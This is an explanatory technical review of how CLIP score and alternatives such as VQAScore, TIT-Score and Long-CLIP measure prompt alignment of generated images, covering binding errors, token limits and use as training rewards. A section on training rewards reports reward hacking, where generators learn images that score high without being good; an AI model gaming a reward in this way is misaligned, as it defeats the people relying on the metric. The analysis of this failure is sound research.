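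This is strong evidence that in simple scenes, both encoders represent binding but in different directions. The probes also support this, since the cosine similarity between the image and text probe weights on CLEVR was 0.20 before the repair and 0.75 afterward.

The evidence on real photographs is weaker. Koishigarina and colleagues compared LABCLIP with NegCLIP, a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues retrained with similar images and shuffled captions in each batch.

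| Test on real photographs | CLIP | LABCLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 63% | 69% | 71% |
| SugarCrepe, swapped captions | 62% | 74% | 75% |

Changing the comparison helped nearly as much as retraining the whole model, but both methods still failed on more than a quarter of the photographs in ARO. In CLEVR, the image probes' accuracy fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, so some of the information may be missing from the embeddings of crowded images. LABCLIP was also slightly worse than CLIP at recognizing single objects.

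### The same failure in generated images

*Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis with Attention Map Control of Diffusion Models* (2023) tested CLIP on colors in images generated from prompts of the form "a blue car and an orange bench". The researchers took 100 images that every human rater had judged correct, which gave 200 objects of known color. For each object, they scored the image against 11 texts, such as "a blue car", "a red car" and "a green car". The correct color got the highest CLIP score for only 43% of the objects.

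CLIP's accuracy of 43% is above the 9% expected from random choice among 11 colors, so CLIP does respond to color. A model that detected both colors in the picture but couldn't match them to the objects would get about 50%. CLIP's result is close to that, although the test doesn't show how many of the errors came from choosing the other object's color.

In the same work, the average CLIP score barely changed when the generator improved. On the full prompts, it was 0.338 for Attend-and-Excite, an earlier method for making Stable Diffusion include every object, and 0.343 for the new method. An object detector's score for the less clearly detected of the two objects rose much more, from 0.44 to 0.60. CLIP score ranked the two methods correctly but greatly understated how much better the new method was at including both objects.

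Newer generators make fewer mistakes of this kind, but CLIP still misses many of them. *WeGenBench* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows images in which a generator swapped the colors of two subjects and CLIPScore was still high, because every requested object and color was somewhere in the picture. These are selected examples, so they show that the failure still happens but not how often.

### How question-based metrics check who has which property

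Question-based metrics differ mainly in how they divide up the prompt:

- **TIFA** uses templates to write questions about the objects, attributes and relations in the prompt, and scores the answers.
- **DSG** (Davidsonian Scene Graph) turns the prompt into a graph of objects and their relations and asks about each part. The score is the share of correct answers.
- **B-VQA**, the BLIP-VQA variant from T2I-CompBench, multiplies the probabilities of "yes" for its separate questions about each object.
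- **DA Score** asks questions about each object together with its attributes.
- **VQAScore** asks one question about the whole prompt.

Suppose the prompt is "a red cube and a blue ball", but the generator draws a blue cube and a red ball. A metric could use four questions (is there a cube, is there a ball, is the cube red, is the ball blue), and the image would pass two and score 0.5. B-VQA would use the questions "a red cube?" and "a blue ball?" and multiply the probabilities of "yes". If the model gave each a probability of 10%, the image would score 0.01. A correct image with two probabilities of 95% would score about 0.90. CLIP could give both images nearly the same score.

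VQAScore, introduced in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), inserts the prompt into a fixed question for a visual question answering model: "Does this figure show 'a red cube and a blue ball'? Please answer yes or no." The score is the probability that the model gives to "Yes", so it can take any value between 0 and 1.

VQAScore avoids CLIP's shortcut through its architecture and its training. CLIP condenses the image into one embedding before any text is involved, and the cosine can use only what that embedding makes easy to compare. In VQAScore's model, CLIP-FlanT5, the image and the question interact inside the network, so the words "red cube" can affect how the network processes the part of the image that shows the cube. The model also learned from 665,000 examples of questions and answers about images, and a question such as "what color is the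 ball?" can't be answered reliably from a list of the colors in the picture.

Li, Lin and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, measured the gain on 1,600 prompts from professional designers. Three raters graded how well images from six generators, including DALL·E 3 and Midjourney 6, matched their prompts. These are the Pearson correlations with the ratings, multiplied by 100:

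| Metric | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 15.1 |
| CLIPScore | 19.3 |
| BLIP-2 score | 25.0 |
| DSG | 32.5 |
| PickScore | 36.6 |
| VQAScore | 46.0 |

*GenAI-Bench* (2024), a longer account of the benchmark, reports an even lower correlation of 16.4 for CLIPScore. With the same vision-language model, asking about the whole prompt at once worked better than splitting it up as DSG does, perhaps because complicated prompts are hard to split without losing some of their meaning.

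Li, Lin and colleagues also used the metrics to choose the best of three to nine images that DALL·E 3 or SDXL had made for the same prompt. Choosing by VQAScore raised the average human rating by 0.2 to 0.3 on a five-point scale, while choosing by CLIPScore left it unchanged or lowered it.

VQAScore's correlation of 0.46 with human ratings still leaves most of the variation in those ratings unexplained. Li, Lin and colleagues report that it can miss fine visual details and make errors on ambiguous wording. In Kasaei and colleagues' test, it had the highest correlation on complex prompts, but its correlation on 3D positions was only 0.339, just above CLIP score's 0.315.

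### Does a better encoder help?

Replacing CLIP with a newer model would keep the convenience of scoring with a single cosine similarity. The evidence so far suggests that this helps a little, but less than using a model that processes the image and text together.

NegCLIP did better than CLIP on ARO, but Lu and colleagues found much less improvement on generated images. They collected human ratings for images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DALL·E 2 made from two sets of 200 prompts. One set, Concept Conjunction, has prompts such as "A red car and a white sheep", and the other, Attribute Binding Contrast, was designed to test binding. The table gives the Spearman correlation of each metric with the ratings.

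| Metric | Conjunction, Stable Diffusion | Conjunction, DALL·E 2 | Binding, Stable Diffusion | Binding, DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| NegCLIP | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| BLIP-2 ITC | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| BLIP-2 ITM | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

NegCLIP was clearly better only on the DALL·E 2 images. ITM, which processes the image and text together, did much better than the three cosine scores on the first set of prompts. On the second set, it was ahead on DALL·E 2 images but no better than ITC on Stable Diffusion images, so joint processing alone doesn't guarantee good binding.

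SigLIP, a later Google model, is trained to classify each image-text pair separately as matching or not, whereas CLIP is trained to pick the right text from a whole batch. SigLIP still embeds images and texts separately, and most of its mismatched pairs still involve different objects, so the same shortcut should work for it.

*Align Beyond Prompts* (Zhang, Tian et al., 2025) compared CLIPScore and SigLIP with 30,867 human ratings of images from eight generators, including GPT-4o, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The Spearman correlation with the ratings, multiplied by 100, was 11.2 for CLIPScore, 16.6 for SigLIP and 43.4 for the paper's own question-based metric, which uses GPT-4o.

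That test, though, focuses on knowledge that the prompt only implies, not on attribute binding. For example, a metal ball placed in water should sink, and a chameleon camouflaged on a red leaf should be red. Similarity to the prompt's wording reveals little about such facts, so the low scores of both encoders are unsurprising. Still, on the same images, changing the method gained about 32 points, compared with about 5 for changing the encoder. The GPT-4o metric also had an advantage because Zhang and colleagues designed it for this task.

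*WeGenBench* gives a more direct comparison on current generators. It ranked 16 of them, including GPT-Image-2, FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image, by human judgments of alignment on 2,000 pairs of images. The ranking from FG-CLIP 2, a newer relative of CLIP built to capture fine detail, had a Spearman correlation of 0.58 with the human ranking, compared with 0.87 for VQAScore. On average, a generator was 2.8 places from its human rank with FG-CLIP 2 and 1.9 with VQAScore.

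A correlation of 0.58 across 16 generators is much better than CLIP score's near-zero correlation on the nine arena generators. The encoder may not explain the whole difference, because the two tests also differ in generators, prompts and what people judged. On individual pairs that it did not score as ties, FG-CLIP 2 agreed with people only 58% of the time, compared with 65% for VQAScore.

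## Images with more detail than the prompt asks for

CLIP often misses errors in an image, and it may also give a lower score to a correct image that shows more than the prompt mentions. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* that, for the same prompt, CLIP regularly scores a plain image that merely matches the words higher than a detailed one that people prefer. If they are right, a generator's CLIP score could fall as its images improve.

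### The formula

Ba and colleagues divide the information in an image into the part it shares with the text and the part the text leaves out, such as texture and atmosphere. They approximate the CLIP score as:

score ≈ shared / √(text × image)

Here "text" is all the information in the prompt, and "image" is all the information in the image, including the shared part. If a prompt contains 10 units of information and the image shows all of them and nothing else, the score is 10 / √(10 × 10) = 1. If the image contains 30 more units, the score drops to 10 / √(10 × 40) = 0.5, although the image still shows everything the prompt asked for.

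With a prompt of 10 units, the score can rise and then fall as generators improve:

| Image | Shared | Extra | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses most of the prompt | 4 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Misses a little | 8 | 6 | 0.68 |
| Shows everything, with some detail | 10 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Shows everything, with rich detail | 10 | 30 | 0.50 |

For small changes, the score rises when the percentage increase in shared information is more than half the percentage increase in the image's total information. A weak generator improves mainly by drawing things from the prompt that it used to leave out, so its score goes up. A strong generator already draws most of what the prompt asks for, so its improvements mostly add extra detail.

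Ba and colleagues assume this formula without deriving it. It has the same form as cosine similarity, with shared information in place of the product of the two embeddings and total information in place of their squared lengths. They don't measure any of these quantities in CLIP. The formula gives a score of 1 to a plain image that matches its prompt perfectly, but real matching pairs score about 0.3, partly because of the modality gap.

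The formula requires every unmentioned detail to turn the image embedding away from the text, which only happens if the encoder records the detail. But Ba and colleagues also say that CLIP's encoders keep only the minimum image information needed for matching. An encoder that dropped all unmentioned detail would give the plain and the detailed image the same score. Chowers and colleagues analyze a tiny training set in which two different images share one caption. The loss is lowest when the embeddings of both images and the caption coincide, so the encoder should ignore whatever distinguishes the images.

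Real captions sometimes mention the lighting or the background, so training encourages the encoder to keep such details. Schrodi and colleagues suggest that it stores those less likely to appear in captions on a smaller scale or in fewer dimensions. Extra detail would then lower the score, but only slightly.

### Short prompts and enriched prompts

To test the idea, Ba and colleagues took 800 short prompts from COCO and DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. Language models added detail to each prompt, and six generators made images from both versions. The table gives the average plain cosine from CLIP and the average match probability from BLIP's ITM component.

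| Generator | CLIP, short | CLIP, enriched | ITM, short | ITM, enriched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.309 | 0.697 | 0.575 |
| SDXL | 0.367 | 0.338 | 0.807 | 0.715 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-T | 0.340 | 0.326 | 0.831 | 0.757 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5-L | 0.356 | 0.334 | 0.881 | 0.800 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 0.349 | 0.335 | 0.866 | 0.800 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.333 | 0.326 | 0.818 | 0.791 |

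Enriching the prompts lowered the CLIP and BLIP scores for all six generators and raised the Aesthetic Score, which does not depend on the prompt. The CLIP scores fell by 0.007 to 0.029. If the shared information stayed the same, the formula implies that the images' total information grew by at most about 18%, far less than the fourfold growth in the worked example.

The images may also have lost some of what the short prompts asked for. Ba and colleagues reject this explanation because they filtered the enriched prompts for irrelevant content, but a generator may not draw everything in a good prompt. The fall in ITM also suggests lost content, because the formula doesn't apply to ITM, which isn't a cosine. If its average is close to a pass rate, the drop for Stable Diffusion 1.5 means that about 12 more images in every 100 failed to match. Nobody rated the alignment of the two sets, so the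 table can't separate the effects of added detail and lost content.

The drop is as large as many differences between generators. On short prompts, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores slightly above FLUX.1-dev, but on enriched prompts FLUX.1-dev leads by 0.017. An image service that rewrites its users' prompts could therefore score lower than one that doesn't, even with the same generator.

Extra detail less clearly explains why two generators score differently on the same prompts. On another set of prompts, Ba and colleagues measured how much information the images contained by how well they compress as JPEG files. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo scored 313 and FLUX.1-dev scored 271. FLUX.1-dev had less detail by this measure, but it also had the lower CLIP score on short prompts. The formula predicts that if two generators are equally well aligned, the one with less detail will have the higher CLIP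 score.

### What people chose

Ba and colleagues also tested metrics on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people chose between two generated images. For each prompt, they added a third image, which Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large generated from an enriched version of the prompt. They ranked this image above the other two without asking people to compare them. The table shows how often each metric agreed with the ranking, where chance is 50%.

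| Metric | Chosen image over rejected image | Enriched image over chosen image |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.3% | 52.8% |
| BLIP ITC | 63.3% | 48.4% |
| BLIP ITM | 63.9% | 58.3% |
| PickScore | 74.8% | 75.4% |
| ICT-HP (Ba and colleagues) | 66.4% | 100% |

Only the first column reflects human choices. In the second, CLIP scores the enriched image higher about half the time, so it doesn't consistently favor the plainer one.

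In *BeautifulPrompt*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to rewrite simple prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Images from the original prompts had the highest CLIP score, 0.27 against 0.24 for images from the rewritten prompts. But when ten experts picked the most desirable images for 200 of the original prompts, they preferred those from the rewritten prompts over each alternative more than 57% of the time.

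This supports the claim that people can prefer images with lower CLIP scores. It doesn't show that CLIP mismeasured alignment, because the experts picked the images they found most desirable. Rewriting a prompt could also change what it asked for. In one published example, "A majestic sailing ship" became "A massive sailing ship", followed by an artist's name and several style terms. Cao and colleagues thought it natural that unchanged prompts scored highest on a measure of consistency with the prompt.

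### A target that doesn't penalize detail

Ba and colleagues propose the ICT (Image-Contained-Text) score, which measures only how much of the text an image contains. In the formula's terms it is shared / text, which gives 1 for both the plain and the detailed image in the worked example. Hartwig and colleagues similarly distinguish checking whether the prompt's elements appear in the image from checking whether the image's elements appear in the prompt, since either can contain things the other lacks. Question-based metrics already make the first check, because their questions come from the prompt.

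Shared information can't be measured directly, so Ba and colleagues created training labels as a proxy. They gave images from enriched prompts a label of 1 and gave each Pick-a-Pic image its CLIP score divided by a threshold, capped at 1. They then fine-tuned a large CLIP model on 360,000 sets of three images to predict these labels. A second model, HP (High-Preference), takes only the image as input and was trained to rank the enriched image first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. ICT-HP multiplies the two models' scores.

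The threshold is a weak substitute for measuring containment. By the paper's formula, the fully aligned image with 30 extra units scores 0.5, so it gets full marks only if the threshold is 0.5 or lower. But an image that shows only a quarter of the prompt and nothing else also scores 2.5 / √(10 × 2.5) = 0.5, so it would get full marks too.

ICT-HP averaged 88.8% accuracy, against 79.0% for PickScore. The whole gain came from comparisons with the enriched images, which ICT-HP identified 100% of the time. On the pairs that people judged, PickScore was 8 points more accurate. The enriched images all came from one newer generator, so a model could score well by recognizing that generator's style.

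Ba and colleagues also used their models to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo. Its GenEval score rose from 0.69 to 0.71 with ICT and to 0.70 with ICT-HP. Ten annotators compared images for 300 prompts and preferred the ICT-tuned generator to the original 56.2% of the time. This rose to 70.9% for the generator tuned with HP, which scores images without using the prompt.

The HP-tuned generator also provides evidence against the paper's explanation. Its images had more information by the JPEG measure (335 against 313), but its CLIP score rose slightly, from 0.340 to 0.342, and its ITM score from 0.831 to 0.836. More detail did not lower the scores when the prompts stayed the same, which makes it more likely that changed or lost content caused some of the drop with enriched prompts.

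Extra content can also be unwelcome. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses one score to reward requested content and another to penalize unwanted additions. The ICT target covers only requested content. Ba and colleagues show, though only with selected examples, that their generator can keep to prompts such as "single green triangle, minimalist geometric element".

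### Similarity scores as training rewards

Flaws in a score matter more when the score is used as a training reward, because the generator learns to produce whatever raises it. If CLIP penalizes extra detail, training on CLIP scores should produce less detailed images. Ba and colleagues warn that this could harm strong generators, although it might help older ones that still leave out parts of the prompt.

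The paper's own test used CLIP as the reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Turbo, and the training collapsed. The Aesthetic Score fell from 6.29 to 5.18, GenEval from 0.69 to 0.13, and the success rate on single objects from 99% to 38%. A generator that had only learned to leave out extra detail would still draw what the prompt requested, so the collapse is poor evidence for a penalty on detail. It looks more like reward hacking, in which a model learns to produce images that score high without being good.

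Other training methods have used CLIP successfully:

- Luo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models*, raised the GenEval score of Show-o, a small generator, from 0.53 to 0.73. Its success rate on prompts with two objects rose from 52% to 90%.
- Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback*, trained Stable Diffusion 3 on CLIP score with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. CLIP score rose from 29.4 to 32.9, and two preference models that played no part in the training also gave higher scores. But the images became much less varied, with a diversity score of 2.77 instead of 4.77.
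- *Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (2025) reports more realism and more complex detail even with plain CLIP as the reward, though the gains were smaller than with preference models.

Some evidence suggests a trade-off between alignment and appearance. In *Soft-Di[M]O* (2025), giving CLIP more weight in a combined reward raised CLIP score from 0.295 to 0.326 and improved GenEval, but lowered HPSv2. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, saw simpler, object-centered scenes after training with an object detector as the reward. They did not test CLIP. There is no obvious reason a detector that checks for requested objects would penalize extra detail, so a reward can produce plain images just by giving no credit for anything beyond those objects.

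Preference rewards have the opposite problem. Hong and colleagues found that training on HPS oversaturated colors, and *DanceGRPO* (2025) describes "oily" images from training on HPS-v2.1 alone. Adding CLIP scores to the reward kept the images more realistic.

#### Noise in a narrow range

CLIP's compressed range creates another problem for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training method. For each prompt, the generator makes a group of images. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each image.

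Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, give an example with two groups of CLIP scores:

| CLIP scores | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0.360, 0.370, 0.380, 0.390 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 0.366, 0.367, 0.368, 0.369 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

The differences in the second group are ten times smaller and may be noise, but training responds to them just as strongly. Sun and colleagues stop dividing by each group's standard deviation and raise the differences to a power above 1, so small ones count much less. With the same rewards on FLUX.1-dev, their method reached 0.67 on GenEval, while the standard method fell to 0.54.

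Luo and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same formula. They argue that CLIP doesn't need an accurate absolute score, since only differences within a group matter. They tested this by scoring ten images with the correct number of objects against prompts with the right number, half of it and double it. The right number scored highest for all ten images, averaging 35.2, compared with 31.0 for half and 31.7 for double. This test changes the text for a fixed image, whereas a training reward has to compare different images for a fixed text. Luo and colleagues also had to replace groups with nearly equal scores, and without this step Show-o reached only 0.60 on GenEval.

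#### Caps and thresholds

One way to limit the damage is to stop rewarding CLIP similarity once it is high enough. *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022) did this when training a model to rewrite prompts. Its relevance reward was min(20 × CLIP − 5.6, 0), which stops growing at a cosine similarity of 0.28. Above that point, the training encouraged more attractive images.

*Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) uses two rewards. One treats CLIP as a pass/fail test, giving an image 1 above a threshold and 0 below it. The other adds an aesthetic factor but still multiplies by the CLIP score above the threshold, so any penalty for extra detail would remain.

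## Prompts longer than the text encoder can read

Ba and colleagues' enriched prompts were longer as well as more detailed, and length causes a separate problem. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, or about three or four sentences, as Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) note in *CLIP Is Shortsighted*. Any text past that limit does not affect the score.

### What happens after the limit

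A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. CLIP's text encoder combines each token with a learned list of numbers that marks its position. It has only 77 of these lists, so it can't process a 78th token. Start and end markers take up two positions, which leaves 75 for the prompt. The encoder ignores anything beyond that, as *Communication breakdown* (2022) points out.

The image descriptions in *A Picture is Worth More Than 77 Text Tokens* (2023) average 1,111 words, or 1,279 CLIP tokens. At that rate, CLIP's 75 usable tokens hold about 65 words, so CLIP score uses only the first third of a 200-word prompt. COCO captions average 13.5 tokens, so the limit didn't affect the COCO tests.

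One prompt in LPG-Bench, the set of long prompts that Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TIT-Score*, is about 265 words long. Its first three sentences describe an astronaut in a worn space suit guarding an abandoned space station, with a star reflected in the visor. In the fourth, the astronaut is tending a garden. The rest describe the flowers, the station's windows, the positions of the astronaut and the garden in the frame, and the colors.

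Even if every word and punctuation mark is a single token, the first three sentences use 72 of the 75 positions. The word "garden" comes more than ten positions after the cutoff. If one generator filled the station with flowers and another left it bare, CLIP score would compare both images with the same text about an astronaut, a suit and a star. The image with the garden could score slightly lower if Ba and colleagues are right that detail missing from the text lowers the score.

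Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, measured how often the cutoff hides an error. They altered 22,000 captions averaging 150 words, for example by changing a red fence to a blue one, and compared the CLIP scores before and after. For 43% of the captions, the change came after the cutoff and the score stayed the same.

BLIP's text encoder accepts longer prompts than CLIP's, with a default maximum of 512 tokens according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. The documentation lists the same default for the component of BLIP-2 that connects images and text. A scoring tool can still cut the text sooner, and a model that accepts a long text may not make full use of it. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) tested how well BLIP matched images with long descriptions cut to different lengths. BLIP's accuracy improved up to 80 to 100 tokens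 and leveled off well before 128.

Some newer encoders accept even less text than CLIP. *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces an embedding model, lists limits of 64 tokens for SigLIP 2 and 32 for PE-Core. Others accept far more. *SLVMEval* (2026), a benchmark for judging long generated videos, computes CLIPScore with Jina CLIP v2, which takes up to 8,192 tokens.

### Why the useful length is shorter than 77

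In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of the 77-token window CLIP uses. They collected 200 similar photographs of city streets, gave each a caption of about 101 words, and had CLIP match captions with photographs using more and more of each caption. Accuracy grew only slowly after 20 tokens, which suggests the encoder made little use of the added text. They put the effective length at no more than 20 tokens and attributed this to CLIP's training captions, which were mostly short and so gave the later positions little training.

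Part of this result may come from the captions. Lavoie and colleagues point out that long captions usually open with a sentence that summarizes the whole picture, so later sentences add less information. But they also showed that position itself matters. When they put copies of "This is a photo." in front of the first two sentences of detailed photo descriptions, about 47 tokens on average, every model they tested became less accurate, even though the useful text was unchanged and still fit in CLIP's window. Swapping the two sentences also lowered every model's accuracy. A CLIP score can therefore depend on whether a prompt names its main subject in the first sentence or the second.

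### What Long-CLIP changes

Long-CLIP extends the window to 248 tokens. Zhang and colleagues kept CLIP's first 20 positions, which were already well trained, and stretched the other 57 to four times their length by interpolating between neighboring positions (20 + 4 × 57 = 248). They then fine-tuned the model on about a million images with long captions.

Fine-tuning CLIP on long captions alone made it much worse with short ones. Long-CLIP therefore trains on both. It matches each image's full embedding to the long caption, and it matches a simplified embedding, which keeps only the strongest components, to a short summary.

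Long-CLIP matches images to captions much better than the original CLIP. On a set of 1,000 city photographs, the ViT-L/14 version of Long-CLIP ranked the right image first for 86.1% of captions, compared with 52.8% for the original. On COCO's short captions, the figure rose from 35.4% to 46.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet's object classes fell slightly, from 75.5% to 73.5%.

Long-CLIP still depends heavily on the beginning of the text. When Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences of long descriptions, its accuracy at finding the right image fell by 9.7%. Removing the first sentence lowered accuracy by 17.1%. They blame the training captions, whose opening summaries let the model find the right match without using the rest.

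*A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) found that 22% to 40% of the long captions it tested also exceeded the new limit of 248 tokens. *β-CLIP* (2025) describes an alternative called TULIP, which has no fixed limit because it encodes the positions of tokens relative to one another.

### Thirteen generators on 250-word prompts

LPG-Bench tests metrics on prompts too long for CLIP to read in full. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to expand 200 themes into prompts averaging more than 250 words, and 13 generators each made one image per prompt, 2,600 in total. Fifteen trained annotators compared pairs of images and chose the one that followed the prompt better, or declared a tie. This gave 12,832 pairs with a clear winner.

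The table shows how often each metric picked the same winner as people, where chance is 50%. It also gives the Spearman correlation between each metric's rankings and people's, first for the 13 images made from each prompt and then for the 13 generators overall.

| Metric | Pairs | Images per prompt | Generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 48.51% | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| BLIP-2 score | 53.59% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
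| VQAScore | 58.20% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| TIT-Score | 66.38% | 0.40 | 0.93 |

Wang and colleagues calculate that a metric must score above 50.73% to be significantly better than guessing, and CLIPScore does not. The true threshold is probably higher, because their calculation treats the pairs as independent even though each image appears in about ten of them.

CLIPScore and people both ranked Qwen-Image first but disagreed about most of the other models. CLIPScore ranked Kolors 2.1 last, and people ranked it fourth. Stable Diffusion 3.5, which uses CLIP as one of its text encoders, ranked second by CLIPScore and 12th by human judgment. PickScore and HPSv2.1, two preference models built on CLIP, also performed at chance, at 49.40% and 49.28%.

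In one example, the BLIP-2 score was 0.9997 for the image that people ranked first and 0.9995 for the images they ranked sixth and ninth. If the score is a matching probability, as these values suggest, it is too close to its maximum of 1 to separate the images much.

The cutoff can't explain all of CLIPScore's failure, because CLIPScore also failed to rank Koo and colleagues' nine arena generators on short COCO captions. VQAScore uses a single question about the whole prompt and still got only 58.20% of the pairs right, so these images are hard to judge even with a metric that isn't based on embeddings.

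#### How TIT-Score works

TIT stands for text-to-image-to-text. The metric has two steps:

1. A vision-language model describes the image in 250 to 350 words, about as long as the original prompt. Its instructions don't include the prompt or ask for a grade.
2. A text embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding, embeds the prompt and the description, and the score is the cosine similarity between them.

This method compares two texts, so it avoids the gap between image and text embeddings, and its embedding model is designed for long texts. The older method of comparing a prompt with a BLIP-2 caption works the same way, but with much shorter descriptions.

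Accuracy depends on which model writes the description. It was 66.38% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.58% with the small open model Qwen2.5-VL 7B, and 59.31% with the weakest model tested. A variant called TIT-Score-LLM, which uses a language model to judge the similarity of the two texts, raised the best result only to 66.51%.

Asking vision-language models to grade the images directly worked much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.51% of the pairs right and Qwen2.5-VL 7B only 9.38%. Qwen's accuracy is far below chance, probably because it often gave both images the same grade, which counts as a wrong answer.

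TIT-Score still gets about a third of the pairs wrong, and its developers tested it only on their own benchmark. It can rank the 13 generators almost as people do because its errors partly cancel out over 200 prompts. Errors that the describing model makes repeatedly, such as miscounting objects, wouldn't cancel out.

### A longer window did not restore discrimination

If the cutoff were the main problem, scoring long prompts with Long-CLIP should help. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) provides a test, with prompts for scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders that satisfy logical constraints, such as "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it." Each prompt also lists the allowed colors, shapes, materials and regions and gives the number of objects.

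The researchers generated images with GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3 Pro Image, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. Two of the researchers marked every object in the images, and these marks were used to determine whether each image met its constraints. They computed CLIPScore with Long-CLIP because the prompts were too long for the original CLIP. Prompts with one constraint fit within Long-CLIP's limit of 248 tokens, but those with three or six were cut off.

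Abraham and colleagues tested the metrics only on prompts with one constraint, so the cutoff did not affect the results. Long-CLIP's scores averaged 0.22 for both correct and incorrect images. Its ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct image scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was between 0.46 and 0.57 depending on the generator, where 0.5 is chance.

The results for FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image are uncertain because fewer than 4% of their images were correct. GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image had many correct and incorrect images, and Long-CLIP couldn't separate the correct images from the incorrect ones either. Its scores had correlations of −0.08 and 0.16 with the human verdicts.

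Long-CLIP's window was long enough, so something else must explain the result. The constraints depend on which object has which property and where each object is, and CLIP's training teaches it little about either. Every prompt also repeats the same list of colors and shapes, which makes the prompts' embeddings more alike. The constraint comes after this list, and Lavoie and colleagues found that Long-CLIP gives later tokens less weight. The test can't separate these causes, and its simple geometric scenes may not represent ordinary long prompts.

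LogicVal's own metric detects each object, classifies its properties and checks the constraints with a logic program. Its ROC-AUC was between 0.88 and 0.98. The metric classifies colors, shapes and materials with an ordinary CLIP ViT-L/14, which compares a crop of one object with short texts, so CLIP is still useful in this task when both the image and the text are simple.

### Scoring a prompt in pieces

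Another way around the limit is to split the prompt into chunks and average the results. *Improving Text Generation on Images with Synthetic Captions* (Koh, Park and Song, 2024) averages the chunks' embeddings and compares that average with the image. *UPME* (2025), a method for evaluating vision-language models, instead averages the cosines computed for several overlapping 77-token windows.

The two methods rank images for the same prompt in the same order. If each chunk's embedding has length 1 and m is their average, then:

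cos(image, m) = (average of the chunks' cosines) / |m|

The length of m, the mean of the chunk embeddings, depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every image. It is usually less than 1, so averaging the embeddings gives higher scores than averaging the chunks' cosines with the image. If two chunks have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, |m| is about 0.89, and an average cosine of 0.27 becomes 0.30. Scores from the two methods are therefore not comparable.

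Averaging the chunk scores covers the whole prompt but dilutes each error. Suppose a prompt has four chunks and a generator leaves out the garden described in the third. If that lowers the third chunk's cosine by 0.08 and leaves the others unchanged, the average falls by only 0.02. With more chunks, the same omission would lower the average even less.

Splitting also removes context. A chunk that begins "He is holding a red umbrella" no longer identifies who "he" is, and a color can end up in a different chunk from its object. Some chunks describe things that a picture can barely show, such as the hum of the space station's machinery in the LPG-Bench prompt. These chunks are likely to score low for any image, so a prompt with more of them would get a lower average score even if the image is just as good.

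A third option is to shorten the prompt. *Q-Eval-100K* (2025) has a language model reduce long prompts to 15 to 25 words and split them into at most three short prompts. The shorter texts fit CLIP's window easily, but the language model is instructed to ignore details, which long prompts are often meant to test.

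## Safety-tuned and edited models whose failures the score missed

Researchers also use CLIP score to compare a generator with an altered version of itself. A developer might change a model so that it no longer produces nude images, then score the images it generates from harmless prompts. If the average hardly moves, the developer concludes that the change did no other harm, which follows only if the score reliably falls when a model gets worse.

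### How developers remove unwanted content

Text-to-image models are trained on images from the web, so they can produce pornography, gore, recognizable faces and imitations of living artists. Training a new model on cleaner data is very expensive, so developers usually modify an existing model. Safety tuning is any such change meant to prevent harmful images. Concept erasure removes a particular target, such as nudity, a celebrity or a painter's style.

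*Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of concept erasure. Fine-tuning methods train the model further, with one objective that suppresses the target and another that protects everything else. Editing methods calculate a direct change to the weights that carry the prompt into the image network. For example, after the edit, "Tom Cruise" has the effect that "person" had before, while names on a protected list keep their old effect. The calculation takes seconds but protects only what is on the list. The third kind leaves the weights unchanged and steers the model away from the target while it generates each image.

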